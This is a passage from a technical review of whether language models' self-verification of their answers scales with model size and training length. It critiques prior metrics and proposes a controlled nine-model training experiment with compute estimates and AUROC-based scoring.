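Earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues supports the idea that models have some self-knowledge beyond a sense of which questions are hard. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Each model's estimate of its chance of knowing the answer averaged about 0.47 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on those only the other got right. The training text can therefore change a model's estimate of whether it knows an answer, even when model size is the same.

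### Harder errors or a biased measure

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, controlled the data most strictly. They trained models of 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and the date. They used a separate run for each training length, with its own learning-rate schedule, so no model was an unfinished checkpoint. They then fine-tuned a copy of each model to detect errors in the original model's answers.

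Detection accuracy tended to rise with model size. But Hron and colleagues point out that this may reflect the larger models' lower error rates, so they preferred the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. On this measure, the errors of larger and longer-trained models were harder to detect, which would mean more compute makes self-verification worse.

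That conclusion is less secure than it looks because this area depends on the error rate, although the paper states that it does not. If half the answers are wrong, a detector that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones has a precision of 89%. If 5% are wrong, the same detector's precision is 30%, although it separates right from wrong answers equally well. The largest models made the fewest errors, so their curves would be lower even with equally good detectors. Hron and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that this imbalance strongly affected their detectors. The remaining errors may still be harder to find, as other studies suggest, but showing this would require an AUROC or a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

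### A decisive experiment

No published study combines all the controls, but the experiment would not be very expensive. A team could train models of three sizes for three lengths of time on the same mixture of text. The table gives each model's compute in FLOPs.

| Parameters | 100 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0 × 10^20 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 6.0 × 10^21 |
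| 3 billion | 1.8 × 10^21 | 5.4 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| 10 billion | 6.0 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 6.0 × 10^22 |

Together, the nine runs take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, slightly more than pretraining Gemma 3 4B. Each model should have its own complete learning-rate schedule and train without distillation from a teacher model, instruction data, or a change in the text mix late in training. Repeating a few runs with new random seeds would show how much scores vary by chance.

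Compute varies a hundredfold across the grid, and three models have nearly equal compute (about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs) with 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens per parameter. The team could therefore estimate the effects of size and training length separately. Michaelov and Bergen used a suitable regression for their Pythia grid:

V = α + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + κ log N log D

V is the verification score, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens. If β₁ and β₂ were equal and κ were zero, only total compute would matter. If β₁ were much larger than β₂, model size would explain most of the trend.

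Fine-tuning all nine models on the same graded solutions would even out their practice at the task. Before and after fine-tuning, each model should judge its own answers and a shared, balanced pool of other models' solutions. If scores rose with compute on the shared pool but not on the models' own answers, the models' judgement would be improving, but their own errors would be getting harder to detect, hiding the improvement.

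The problems need to range from very easy to hard, because the smallest models would solve almost nothing on GSM8K. They also need to be new. The team could use freshly generated arithmetic problems with varying numbers of steps, and word problems written after it had fixed its training text. Since the team controls that text, it can also search it for copies of the problems.

The main score should be AUROC calculated within each question, so that a model can't raise its score by recognizing hard questions. Balanced accuracy would show how accurate the verdicts are, and the relative gap would allow comparison with Song and colleagues. The pool of answers must be large because the effects may be small. With 5,000 answers, half of them right, the standard error of an ordinary AUROC near 0.87 is about 0.005, which is small enough to detect a gain of 0.025 between two models but not one of 0.006.

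The team should also record which problems each model can solve. If larger models judged better only on problems they could solve, compute would be improving judgement by improving problem solving. If they also judged better on problems that none of the nine models could solve, that would be evidence that their judgement itself was better.

The main limitation is scale, because the largest model in the grid would have about as much pretraining compute as Qwen-1.5 4B, near the bottom of the range that Song and colleagues studied. Adding a model with 30 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens would take 5.4 × 10^23 FLOPs, more than four times as much as the other nine models combined.
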